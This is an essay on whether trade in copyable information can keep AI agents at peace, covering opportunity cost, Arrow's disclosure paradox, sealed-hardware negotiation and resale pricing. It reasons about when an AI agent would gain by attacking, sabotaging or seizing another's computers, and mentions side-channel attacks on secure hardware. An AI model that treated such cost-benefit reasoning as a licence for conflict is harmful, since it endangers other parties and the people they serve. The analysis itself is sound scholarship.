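# Trade in Copyable Information and Lasting Mutual Reliance Between AI Agents

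## What commercial peace requires and why information is an unusual good

Commercial peace is the claim that trade makes conflict between the trading parties less likely. Political writers have made this claim about war between states since the eighteenth century. The same reasoning applies to any two parties that could either trade with or attack each other, including AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying and selling, for itself or for someone else. Conflict between two agents might mean theft, sabotage, or one seizing the computers the other runs on.

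Much of what AI agents have to sell is information, such as ideas, program code, data and trained models. A buyer can copy all of these and, once it has them, may need nothing more from the seller. It is an open question whether this trade can give two agents a lasting reason to stay at peace.

### The opportunity-cost argument

The usual argument for commercial peace is based on opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by choosing something else. An agent that attacks its trading partner gives up their trade, so a self-interested agent will not attack if the trade is worth more to it than anything it would gain by attacking.

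Suppose a buyer gets grain from a neighbour every year, and the grain is worth 10 a year to the buyer beyond the price it pays. (The units are arbitrary.) A gain next year is worth less than the same gain today, so economists multiply each future gain by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every year of waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, next year's grain is worth 9 today and the following year's 8.1. The whole series, from next year on, adds up to

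10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

This 90 is the buyer's cost of a break: the present value of the future gains it loses if the trading relationship ends. Write *G* for what the buyer expects to gain from conflict after subtracting the costs of the fighting itself, *v* for the yearly gain from trade and *δ* for the discount factor. The buyer refrains from conflict when

*G* < *v* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

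A conflict that would bring this buyer 50 is not worth starting, because the buyer would lose 90 from the break in trade. The result depends on the buyer's patience. At a discount factor of 0.8, the buyer would lose only 40 from a break in the same grain trade, so it attacks. It attacks whenever the discount factor is below 5/6, or about 0.83.

If the seller earns 4 a year from these sales beyond what it could earn elsewhere, a break costs it 36, so a conflict worth 50 tempts it even though it does not tempt the buyer. Peace through trade therefore requires mutual reliance, a relationship in which a break costs both sides a lot.

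### Montesquieu, Kant and Angell

Montesquieu gave an early statement of the idea in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). In one of its books, recently published in English as *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce* (2024), he wrote that two nations that trade become "reciprocally dependent", because one has an interest in buying and the other in selling, and that all unions rest on mutual needs. He also thought that commerce acquaints nations with one another's customs and so cures prejudice and softens manners. Softer manners might outlast any particular contract, but mutual need ends once either side no longer needs the other. However, he wrote that people who live by the commercial spirit alone put a price on every human action and do even small kindnesses for money.

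Half a century later, Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* dropped the claim about manners and kept the one about self-interest. Kant argued that the spirit of commerce, which cannot coexist with war, sooner or later takes hold of every state, and that states then try to prevent wars by mediation even without moral motives. He thought the related problem of designing a constitution could be solved even for a race of devils, provided they can think. The commercial argument likewise does not depend on goodwill, which makes it attractive for agents whose goodwill cannot be taken for granted.

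Kant also saw that trade and conquest can go together. He describes European powers that brought soldiers into India under the pretence of setting up trading posts, then used the soldiers to oppress the inhabitants. The opportunity-cost condition allows for this. An agent strong enough to take the grain does not lose it by fighting, so the grain moves to the other side of the inequality and becomes part of *G*.

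The British writer Angell (1910) tried to close that gap in *The Great Illusion* by arguing that modern wealth cannot be taken. He held that wealth in an advanced economy consists largely of credit and commercial contracts. A conqueror who confiscates property destroys the credit that gave it value, and because finance crosses borders, the conqueror's own credit collapses too. If the conqueror respects property instead, the wealth stays with its owners. When Germany annexed Alsace, Angell wrote, no individual German secured a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. On this view, *G* is close to zero or negative, whatever the trade is worth.

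According to the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, Angell argued that war was irrational, and that naive but common beliefs about power drove states into it. Readers have often taken him to have declared war impossible four years before the First World War began, but in his own 1913 preface he distinguished saying war is impossible from saying it is futile. The distinction matters for the condition above because *G* stands for the gain an agent expects. Rulers who expect wrongly will start a war that leaves them poorer, which is why Angell put his hopes in changing opinion. An AI agent that misjudged the gain from an attack would be in the same position.

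### Sensitivity and vulnerability

The figure of 90 holds only if the buyer can never replace the grain. Suppose that after trade breaks off, the buyer goes without grain for one year and then finds another supplier, whose grain is worth 8 a year to it instead of 10. It loses 10 in the first year and 2 in each year after that, for a discounted total of 9 + 16.2 = 25.2. A conflict worth 50 to the buyer would now leave it better off, even though its first-year loss is unchanged.

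Keohane and Nye (2012), in *Power and interdependence*, a standard work of international relations first published in 1977, call the two kinds of hurt sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is an actor's liability to costly effects from outside before it has changed its policies in response. Vulnerability is its liability to go on suffering costs after it has changed them. In their main example, two countries that each import 35 per cent of their petroleum look equally sensitive to a price rise, but if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is more vulnerable. They also plot the costs over time for three imaginary countries. The country hit hardest at the start changes its policy and, a period later, has reduced the cost almost to nothing, while the other two cannot reduce theirs as much. In a footnote they add that a full account would discount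 the later costs, as the calculation above does.

Commercial peace requires vulnerability, meaning losses that last even after an agent has adjusted to the end of trade. An agent deciding whether to attack compares the gain with everything it will lose over time. If it can soon replace what it lost, a painful first year matters little in that comparison. Sensitivity, the loss an agent suffers before it adjusts, matters most when the agent is impatient and gives little weight to later years, so the argument for peace between patient agents can't rest on it.

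The volume of trade is therefore a poor measure of reliance. Keohane and Nye note that the United States imported about 85 per cent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but that this alone did not make it vulnerable to the exporters, because vulnerability also depended on how much time and money substitutes would take. They also distinguish interdependence from interconnectedness, in which transactions may be plentiful but ending them would do little harm. A country that imports all its oil depends on continued supply in a way that a country importing furs and perfume of the same value does not. Two AI agents could likewise exchange thousands of messages and payments a day and lose little if the exchange stopped.

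The grain trade between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how much the two measures can differ. Between 1972 and 1975 Soviet purchases sharply raised American grain prices, so the American economy was highly sensitive to them. The Soviet Union was also sensitive because it counted on the American surplus. But the two countries' alternatives were very unequal. The American government could store the grain, accept lower prices at home or give more food aid, whereas the basic Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. Keohane and Nye conclude that the United States could use the trade as a bargaining tool as long as its government kept control of the policy. They see uneven dependence as above all a source of power for the less dependent side, and they warn against assuming that interdependence brings cooperation.

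Vulnerability can even be a reason to fight. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, contrasts the liberal view that interdependence makes war more costly with the realist view that interdependence makes states vulnerable, and that they may try to escape this by seizing what they need. He finds considerable evidence for both. Japan is the familiar example for the realist view. When the United States exploited its vulnerability to an economic embargo in 1940–41, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. The opportunity-cost condition explains this case well enough. Under the embargo, Japan had little American trade left to lose, and its need for the goods made seizing them elsewhere more attractive.

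The political scientist Dale Copeland, whose book Snyder reviews, concludes that the effect of interdependence depends on what states expect of future trade. If the buyer in the grain example believes there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the seller will stop supplying for good, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The loss from a break then falls from 90 to 10 × 0.81 / 0.19, or about 42.6. A conflict worth 50 is now worthwhile, even though the grain is as valuable as before and nobody has interrupted a shipment.

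A further difficulty is that if trade makes one side reluctant to fight, its opponent may take advantage of that and push harder. For this reason, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that the net effect of trade on the likelihood of war could be indeterminate. Game theorists disagree, and in at least one model where the parties are uncertain about each other, higher opportunity costs do make war less likely. Either way, the commercial argument requires that a break cause a large and lasting loss, even if that loss does not guarantee peace.

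### Goods that the buyer keeps

The argument so far has assumed that traded goods are like grain, which people eat and need more of the next year. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a paper on what drives economic growth, provides terms for describing goods that behave differently. A good is rival if its use by one firm or person prevents its use by another. Any number of parties can use a nonrival good, such as a chemical formula or a computer program, without leaving less of it for the others. A good is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it.

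Romer treats rivalry as purely technological, but excludability as dependent on both technology and law. Most rival goods are excludable. A parking space at a shopping centre is an exception, because keeping people out of it costs more than the space is worth. Basic scientific research is neither rival nor excludable, which is why governments pay for so much of it. Program code is nonrival, and its owner can make it excludable through laws against copying or through encryption. Romer's theory of growth is mostly about goods that are nonrival but excludable, because a firm will pay for research only if it can keep at least part of the benefit.

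His example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. A growing town has to buy more from the grain merchant each year, but if the firm had bought its design from someone else, it could grow tenfold without buying from the designer again.

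Thomas Jefferson described this kind of good in 1813. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, he wrote that a person can possess an idea exclusively only by keeping it to himself. Ideas are nonrival, because whoever receives one does not lessen the giver's share, just as someone who lights a candle at Jefferson's "receives light without darkening me". The same passage adds that the receiver of an idea "cannot dispossess himself of it", a remark that is quoted less often but bears more directly on commercial peace. In a quarrel, a grain merchant can stop deliveries, and the seller of a machine can demand it back. The seller of an idea can do neither to any effect, and the buyer could not return it even if he wished to. A buyer can delete a computer file, but the seller has no easy way to know that no other copy exists. Jefferson's own purpose was legal. *Thomas Jefferson to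 Isaac McPherson*, a longer extract from the letter, disputes the claim that inventors have a natural and inheritable right to their inventions.

Suppose the seller offers a formula instead of grain, and it is also worth 10 a year to the buyer. The buyer pays once and the seller delivers once. From next year on, the buyer has 10 a year whether the two stay at peace or fight. The cost of a break to the buyer is therefore 0, so a conflict that would bring it 50 is worthwhile, and so is one that would bring it 1. The seller already has its money, so it loses nothing by a break either.

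What a buyer loses by attacking depends on whether the seller has already delivered the formula. The day before delivery, a buyer who expected the formula had 90 to lose, exactly as with grain, because the seller could still withhold it. A seller can therefore have excludability, in Romer's sense, against a particular buyer before delivery and lose it afterward. Where law or encryption still lets the seller switch off the buyer's use after delivery, the buyer keeps something to lose by attacking, and how much depends on how hard the lock is to break. Law is unlikely to help much between parties in open conflict.

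Any durable good has some of this effect, copyable or not. Suppose a tractor lasts ten years, is worth 10 a year to the farmer beyond its price, and comes from only one maker. Just after delivery, a break would deprive the farmer only of replacements from the eleventh year on, a loss with a present value of about 31.4, which is too little to outweigh a gain of 50. As the tractor wears out, though, that loss rises back towards 90, and the farmer becomes dependent again without anyone having planned it. A formula does not wear out, although it may go out of date. Because it is nonrival, the buyer can also use it in a second field or factory without buying it again, so the buyer's growth does not renew the need either.

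Information may weaken the other side of the inequality as well. Angell argued that a conqueror gains nothing by confiscating wealth, because the wealth loses its value along with the credit behind it. But a stolen formula works as well for the thief as for its owner, even if the owner's credit collapses. *G* can therefore be larger than Angell allowed when the target is information, at least if the attacker has the skill to use what it takes. However, two agents can use the same formula at once, unlike a sack of grain, which removes one of the oldest reasons for fighting over a thing. The owner may still mind, since it loses the chance to charge for the formula or its lead over rivals.

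### The question for AI agents

People who trade in ideas have usually had their own skill to sell too. Romer contrasts a design with a person's ability to add. The ability is tied to one body, which can be in only one place and work on only a few problems at a time, and training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. Skill is therefore a rival good, and someone who has bought a design from an engineer may well need the engineer again.

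For AI agents much of that contrast disappears. What a trained model can do depends on its parameters, which are a long list of numbers in a file. Whoever holds the file can copy it for little more than the cost of storage, and the same is true of the code and written instructions an agent uses for particular tasks. An agent that sold such a file would be selling something close to the engineer along with the design. The buyer would still need processors to run it, which are rival goods, but could get them from someone other than the seller. If AI agents trade mainly in such files, the formula, with its cost of a break of 0, describes their situation better than the grain does.

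Information is hard to sell because a buyer can hardly judge it without seeing it and can resell it once it has it. If agents overcome these obstacles, their reliance on each other might still last in several ways. A seller could deliver a large body of information in pieces, with a payment for each, so that both sides have something left to lose for most of the exchange. Two agents that keep making discoveries could share them, each giving away its latest idea because it expects the other's next one. An agent could keep its knowledge to itself and sell only the use of it, as an accountant prepares accounts without teaching clients to do so. It could sell information that soon goes out of date, such as market prices or reports of newly found software flaws, so that the buyer always needs the next delivery. Agents that trade mostly in information might also depend on each other for things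 that neither can copy, such as computing hardware or electricity.

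## Letting a buyer inspect information before paying

Two agents can't come to rely on each other's information unless they trade it. Before paying for a formula, a buyer wants to know whether it works. If the seller reveals the formula, the buyer can copy it and leave without paying, but if the seller keeps it hidden, the buyer has to pay for something it can't judge.

### The disclosure problem and hold-up

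A buyer does not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have got it without paying. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox"; it is also known as Arrow's paradox or the disclosure problem. Arrow was explaining why private firms invest too little in invention. He saw that the paradox would disappear if sellers could keep a property right in the use of their information, but he doubted that any law could fully secure such a right, because using information productively reveals part of it and employees take what they know to other firms.

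Without that right, Arrow suggested, a buyer may go by the average past value of information of the same kind. Suppose half the formulas are worth 100 to a buyer and the other half are worth nothing. A buyer that can't tell them apart will pay at most 50. An owner that could earn 60 by using a good formula itself won't sell at that price, so only the worthless formulas stay on the market, and buyers eventually learn to pay nothing.

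*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the problem as a game. An inventor has an idea worth *w* if a buyer invests in it. Using the idea alone, the inventor would get only a fraction *a* of *w*. The inventor discloses a part of the idea worth *d*, anywhere from nothing to the whole. The buyer then either invests at a price *P* or expropriates, meaning it uses what it has learned without paying.

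| Buyer's choice | Inventor receives | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | *P* + *a*(*w* − *d*) | *d* − *P* |
| Expropriate | *a*(*w* − *d*) | *d* |

The buyer gains exactly *P* more by expropriating than by paying, however much the inventor has disclosed, so a buyer that cares only about this deal never pays. The inventor foresees this and discloses nothing, because it would lose *a* on every unit of value disclosed and get nothing in return. It keeps *aw*. If *w* is 100 and *a* is 0.6, the inventor ends up with 60 and the buyer with 0, although together they could have had 100. Disclosing only a part doesn't help, because the buyer would take that part without paying. Economists call this hold-up, where one side takes advantage of the other's earlier investment or disclosure to pay less than expected.

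Stephenson and colleagues illustrate this problem with John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors work out their longitude. The British authorities had offered a very large reward for a solution. In the paper's account, once Harrison had revealed his clock, officials kept changing the conditions for payment, and he could not pressure them by threatening to take the design back. He was paid only after forty years and the intervention of King George III. A seller who died sooner or lacked the king's help would have gone unpaid, as the game predicts.

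Non-disclosure agreements and patents exist to deal with this, but they only help after the misuse has happened. The injured party has to notice it, which in principle means watching every possible use of the idea, then prove it and go to court. Some inventors stay silent instead. Stephenson and colleagues cite Dushnitsky and Shaver's study of 1,600 start-up ventures seeking funding, which found that many relationships with investors never form because the entrepreneur may fear imitation. AI agents that no court can easily reach would get even less help from the law.

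### Threatening to tell a competitor

An inventor who reveals an idea before being paid still has some leverage, because he can also reveal it to the buyer's competitors. Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, analysed an inventor who has little money and an invention that is valuable, easy to imitate and without legal protection. The inventor can negotiate a contract before revealing the invention, or reveal it first and then negotiate with a buyer who already knows it. They found that such an inventor can still expect a sizable share of the invention's market value if he reveals it first. If he then told a competitor, the buyer would have to share a market it could have had to itself, so the buyer offers to pay him enough that he does better by not telling anyone else.

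Yearly payments for exclusivity can also help keep the peace, because they give both sides something to lose even after the buyer has the information. Suppose the formula that is worth 10 a year to its buyer would be worth only 4 a year if a competitor had it too. The buyer would pay up to 6 a year to prevent that. If the two settle on 3 a year, the buyer keeps 7 a year, against 4 if the arrangement collapses. A break therefore costs the buyer 3 a year, which has a present value of 27 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the competitor would pay nothing for the formula, a break costs the seller 27 as well.

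But the buyer loses only if the seller can still reveal the formula. An attack that destroyed the seller, or the seller's copy of the formula, would end the payments and the danger of disclosure, leaving the buyer with the full 10 a year. The threat that gets the seller paid therefore adds 27 to what the buyer could gain from a successful attack. The threat also fails if the competitor discovers the formula independently or if the buyer doesn't mind others having it.

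### Agents that inspect and forget

An idea shown to a person cannot be taken back, because people cannot forget on request. A language model, the kind of program behind most current AI agents, can come much closer to forgetting on request. Reading a text does not by itself change the model's parameters. The text is held in the model's context, the working record that the surrounding software passes to it with each request, and if the software deletes that record, the model keeps nothing of what it read.

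Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market called the Information Bazaar around this ability. A buyer's agent receives a question and a budget from the person it works for and posts the question on a bulletin board. Agents working for document owners search their collections and reply with offers. Each offer includes the price and the full passage, so the buyer's agent can read it before buying. Software narrows the offers to three, and the agent decides which to buy. The market then erases the rejected passages from the agent's memory. The agent keeps the passages it bought, may ask follow-up questions based on them, and then writes an answer for the person it works for.

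The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models. The researchers selected 110 questions, each written with a model's help from one passage that answered it, so they could check whether an agent bought the right passage. They compared agents that could read the passages before buying with agents that saw only the titles of the paper and the section. With inspection, GPT-4 bought the right passage and nothing else 17 per cent more often, Llama 2 18 per cent more often and GPT-3.5 about 5 per cent more often. Llama 2 agents that could inspect also wrote better answers for the same money. Without inspection, answer quality stopped improving once an agent spent about 50 credits, roughly the price of five average passages.

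GPT-4 judged answer quality, and in a check of 50 of its verdicts it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. The agents made some odd purchases. When the researchers offered the same information twice in different words, GPT-3.5 tended to buy both copies unless its instructions made it debate the choice first, and Llama 2 seemed biased against cheap passages. These models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably shop better, so the lasting contribution is the design, which lets a buyer examine information in full but keep it only after paying.

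Inspection does not remove every advantage the seller has, because the seller still chooses what to show. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of a buyer that is forecasting an event and initially thinks it 10 per cent likely. The seller knows one fact that would raise the estimate to 40 per cent and a second that would bring it back down to 20. If the buyer values information by how much it seems to improve the forecast, then under the paper's scoring rule it will value the first fact alone at about 0.31 and the two together at about 0.04. The seller therefore does better by showing only the first fact, which misleads the buyer even though the seller hasn't lied and the buyer has read everything it was offered.

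The proposed remedy is to let the buyer's agent inspect information about the information on offer, to whatever depth it can afford, before deciding whether to buy. The agent also has to keep what it buys at the deeper levels. In one example, an agent choosing between rice and raw or boiled legumes learns that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. While deciding which of these facts to buy, it also learns that boiling removes the toxins. If it forgets this, it will eat the rice, although boiled legumes were the best choice.

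### Forgetting as a commitment

The sellers in the Bazaar depend on whoever runs the market to erase what buyers have read. Agents that distrust each other would need better assurance, since a program that claims to have deleted a text may have kept a copy. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) treat forgetting as a commitment that limits what an agent can do later, so that others can rely on that limit now. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done, and the paper examines what changes if a player can publicly take a pill that erases chosen memories.

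In their version of Arrow's paradox, a spy in Moscow wants to sell a list of names to the KGB. The KGB won't pay before checking the names, and it has no reason to pay afterwards. With the pill, it can pay first, through an intermediary, and hold the spy in custody while it checks. If it likes the list, the spy keeps the money and goes free. If it doesn't, it takes the pill and gets its money back. Pretending to dislike the list would gain the KGB nothing, because it gets the refund only after it has forgotten the names. It can also require the spy to take a pill so that he can't sell the names to anyone else.

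Another of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, concerns repeated trade. A shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days, knowing only that the most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day charges 0.3, then raises the price to 0.6 if the customer bought, since the purchase shows that the customer is keen. Some customers expect this and hold back on the first day, so the shopkeeper earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A shopkeeper who forgets the customer each night charges 0.5 both times and earns an average of 0.5 in total. Forgetting helps because customers no longer have to worry that buying on the first day will raise the price on the second.

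The ability to forget can also block the use of reputation. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer and a carpet seller who each hold out to seem stubborn. A buyer who visibly forgets how long the bargaining has lasted can't be worn down, so the seller gives in. But good reputations depend on memory too. An agent that erases its record of past dealings loses the evidence of who treated it fairly, and those partners lose the credit they hoped to get for it.

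Schlegel and Sun also suggest that states that might fight could each send a general to inspect the other's weapons, negotiate based on what both have seen, and then have the generals forget the details. A state that knows it would lose a war has less reason to start one. Angell's hope for peace also rested on correcting mistaken expectations, but this approach does not require trade between the parties. The settlement would still reveal some information, since a state that concedes a great deal has probably seen a strong opponent.

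### Negotiating inside sealed hardware

For software, the closest equivalent of the pill is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that runs a known program on data the processor's operator cannot read. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed certificate of which program is running, which remote users can check before sending their secrets. Such hardware is commercially available. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements on one generation of NVIDIA's AI processors in which the protection slowed language models by no more than 7 per cent.

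Stephenson and colleagues use a sealed area to solve their own game. The negotiation has five steps:

1. The inventor learns what its idea is worth, and the buyer does not.
2. Each side decides whether to send an agent into the sealed area. If either refuses, they are back in the hold-up game.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget that the agent can't exceed. The inventor gives its agent the idea, or as much of it as the hardware can safely protect.
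4. Inside, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price. The buyer's agent makes an offer or leaves. The inventor's agent checks the offer and then accepts or leaves.
5. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If either leaves, or an agreed time runs out, the program deletes everything.

The price comes from Nash bargaining, a standard rule under which two parties choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Without a deal the inventor has *aw* and the buyer has 0. Let *x* be what the inventor gains on top of *aw*. The buyer then gets the rest, (1 − *a*)*w* − *x*, and the product to maximise is

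*x* × [(1 − *a*)*w* − *x*].

The two factors add up to a fixed amount, so their product is largest when they are equal, which means that *x* = (1 − *a*)*w* / 2. The inventor receives

*aw* + (1 − *a*)*w* / 2 = *w* × (1 + *a*) / 2.

With *w* at 100 and *a* at 0.6, the inventor gets 80 and the buyer 20, compared with 60 and 0 in the hold-up game. The inventor would get half the idea's value if they could do nothing with it alone, and would have no reason to sell if they could earn its full value alone.

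The model also allows for a buyer's agent that pays too much or too little at random. The inventor's agent rejects every offer that is too low, so half the deals fail when overpaying and underpaying are equally likely. The budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay in the others. In one example, the idea is worth between 0 and 1 and the inventor's share is 0.6. Without a budget cap, the buyer stops gaining on average once the largest possible error reaches 0.4, while a cap lets it tolerate errors of up to 0.6.

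Cryptography can also prove that an idea has some property without revealing the idea, but Stephenson and colleagues see two drawbacks. First, a buyer has to know which properties to ask about. Given proof that the thing for sale lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, it might expect a forklift and end up with an elephant. Second, the proof can reveal too much. During the Second World War, merely confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. Sealed negotiation avoids the first problem, since the buyer's agent sees the thing itself, but it still leaks a little, because the buyer learns something about the information from whether its agent made a deal.

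The buyer's agent must also be able to judge the idea inside the sealed area. It could run program code there, or test a trained model on its own questions. A new drug or a marine clock would need trials in the outside world, so the agent could examine only records that the seller supplied. The method therefore suits trade between AI agents in code and models better than most trade in inventions.

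### How large a secret the hardware can protect

Sealed hardware can be broken into, often most easily by the firm that operates it. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret into shares held by several providers. Any *k* shares are enough to rebuild the secret, and fewer reveal nothing. The remaining danger is that *k* providers conspire, but the secret is safe if conspiring would cost them more than they would gain.

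Let *p* be the chance that any one provider's breach comes to light, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* escape notice is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If nobody notices, each conspirator gets an equal part of the secret's value, *w*/*k*. If somebody does, each pays a penalty *C*. Conspiracy doesn't pay when

(1 − *p*)^*k* × *w*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] × *C*.

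Rearranged, this gives the largest secret the arrangement can protect:

*w* ≤ *k* × *C* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For three conspirators with a detection chance of 0.2 each, (1 − *p*)^*k* is 0.512, so the limit is 3 × 0.488 / 0.512, or about 2.86 times the penalty. At the same detection chance, a single provider could safely be trusted with a secret worth at most a quarter of the penalty, while a group of five would profit from conspiring only if the secret were worth more than ten times the penalty.

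The main text of the paper prints this threshold next to an inequality that doesn't produce it. The inequality uses *p*^*k* as the chance of detection, which is the chance that all the conspirators get caught. Taken literally, it would make large conspiracies safer for the conspirators than small ones, and it would put the limit in the example at about 0.024 times the penalty, more than a hundred times lower than the threshold gives. An appendix has the consistent form, where detection means that at least one breach comes to light.

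Even the corrected formula is generous, because it assumes that conspirators who get caught gain nothing, although information can't be taken back once they have it. If they keep the benefit of the secret and also pay the penalty, the condition becomes *w*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] × *C*, and the limit in the example falls from 2.86 to about 1.46 times the penalty. When the secret's value is above the limit, the inventor can still disclose part of the idea inside the sealed area and hold back the rest.

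To estimate the limit in dollars, Stephenson and colleagues imagine five cloud providers, any three of whom could rebuild the secret. They assume that each breach has a 0.5 per cent chance of discovery and that conspiracies are easier to spot than separate breaches. The penalty is the profit a provider would lose if customers stopped using its sealed hardware, which they estimate at about $7.5 billion. The resulting limit is about $1 billion. Without the assumption that conspiracies are easier to spot, it falls to about $340 million. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the detection rate is the hardest to check because a breach that nobody noticed would leave no record.

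This penalty also comes from losing a continuing relationship, since a provider behaves because it wants to keep customers who pay every month. The sealed sale lets two agents trade without relying on each other, but only because the provider, a third party, relies on its customers' continued business. Agents powerful enough to own their processors and care little about outside customers would need someone else to hold the secret.

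The hardware can also leak secrets without any deal with its operator. Researchers have extracted secrets from sealed areas by timing the processor's operations, tracking which parts of memory a program uses, and exploiting work the processor does in advance based on guesses. Someone with physical access to the machine has more ways to attack it. Careful programming and physical security reduce these risks, and manufacturers repair faults as people find them, but a repair can't undo an earlier leak. An attestation shows which program is running, but it can't rule out that someone has found a new way to spy on it.

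### Whether present models use the protection

In the theory, an inventor's agent inside the sealed area should disclose everything, because a buyer that refuses the deal learns nothing. But an AI agent cannot independently sense where it is running and has to rely on the text in its context. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten language models respond to different kinds of evidence about where they are running. Each model played a seller's agent answering a buyer's question about an invention, with five repetitions for each combination of ten inventions and four kinds of evidence, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

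| Evidence given to the seller's agent | Mean disclosure score |
|---|---|
| A statement that it is not in a sealed environment | 0.303 |
| A statement that it is in one | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and an attestation check that passes | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and an attestation check that fails | 0.091 |

The bare statement raised disclosure by almost half, although anyone could have written it. A passing check, which is the evidence that should matter, added only 0.023 on average. A failing check cut disclosure by 0.354 from the level with the statement alone, and disclosure fell in all ten models, by 40 to 99 per cent. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect danger signals but cannot reliably verify safety.

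The average effect of a passing check was small, but models responded very differently. Seven disclosed more after a passing check and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.569 to 0.163 and GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. An inventor choosing an agent for a sealed negotiation would therefore need to know how that model behaves. Even the higher scores were well short of the full disclosure the theory depends on.

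To save money and time, Bottazzi and Park did not run the agents in sealed hardware, and they simulated the check with a tool that returned a fixed answer. A model that doubted the passing result was right about its situation, so some apparent failures to verify safety may be reasonable caution. Repeating the test in real sealed hardware would raise a problem that they leave open, since outsiders cannot read what an agent says there and so could not score it. They also treat disclosure as a measure of how safe a model thinks its surroundings are, but acknowledge that the link may be more complicated for some models.

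Bottazzi and Park had earlier run a trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. They compared ordinary negotiation with a version in which players could discuss secret pacts and nothing would leak if they failed to agree. They expected more alliances in the second version, but the AI players formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park think the players did not recognise the protection they had, and they ran the later experiment to test this explanation. They report the trial in a single paragraph without figures, so it can't settle the matter. Players may also have had less to gain from frankness when a failed negotiation left no record of it. This possibility follows from Schlegel and Sun's point about reputation.

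### After the sale

Suppose all of this worked perfectly, with secure hardware and agents that trusted it as much as they should. Until delivery, a buyer of the formula would lose 90 from a break with the seller, ignoring the price. An open demonstration would reduce that loss to 0 before the buyer had paid anything. Sealed inspection prevents this because the buyer's agent can study the whole formula and turn it down without the buyer obtaining it. The buyer still has 90 to lose and can come back with a better offer.

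If the agents agree, the program gives the buyer the formula permanently, and the buyer then loses nothing if the relationship ends, just as after an ordinary sale. Bargaining power decides whether the seller gets 80 or 50 per cent of the value, but in either case the buyer stops needing the seller once it has the formula. Making the buyer forget the formula protects the seller when the buyer refuses the offer, but it gives a buyer that accepts no reason to return.

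Making the seller forget the formula too, as the KGB does to the spy, would make the deal safer for the buyer but weaken the relationship further. A seller that no longer knows the formula can't threaten to tell a competitor, so the buyer loses the one reason Anton and Yao found for keeping the seller content. To give the buyer a reason to return, the seller would have to hold something back or offer something new. It could release the formula in paid pieces, or keep it in the sealed area and sell only the results. Sealed inspection would make each new sale easier to arrange, but the seller would still have to produce information that the buyer wants and cannot work out for itself.

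## What happens when buyers can resell

A sealed negotiation can get a buyer to pay for a formula, but the buyer then has a copy as good as the seller's and can sell it to the next customer. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022) models how this affects prices. In the model, the seller cannot ban resale, but at first nobody else has the information, each buyer already knows what it is worth, and she can charge each buyer a different price. Even so, unless she collects money in advance, she earns at most a share of what the information is worth to one buyer, however many buyers there are.

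### Bargaining one pair at a time

In the model, agents meet in random pairs, and any agent can trade with any other. When an agent that has the information meets one that doesn't, they can trade it for money or wait for another chance. They trade only if together they gain more by trading now than by waiting, and the price divides the extra gain in a fixed proportion, which is half each in the examples below. A buyer uses the information and can sell copies of it from then on. No agent, including the original seller, can make a binding promise not to sell.

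Ali and colleagues begin with what economists call Markovian behaviour, which depends only on who already has the information and not on past payments. Suppose the information is worth 1 to each of two buyers, A and B. If neither could resell it, the seller would charge each 0.5 and earn 1 in total.

Now suppose that they can resell and that A already has a copy. B can buy from the seller or from A. Each pair of agents meets λ times a year on average, and everyone discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*. Let γ = λ/(*r* + 2λ), which is slightly less than a half. It is the chance that B's next meeting is with one particular holder rather than the other, reduced a little for the delay. A holder that sells to B now receives the price *p*, while a holder that waits can expect only γ*p*, because B may meet the other holder first. B gains 1 − *p* by buying now and 2γ(1 − *p*) by waiting, because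 either holder will do. The price makes the two gains from trading now equal:

*p*(1 − γ) = (1 − *p*)(1 − 2γ).

Solving for *p* gives (1 − 2γ)/(2 − 3γ), which simplifies to

*p* = 1 / (2 + λ/*r*).

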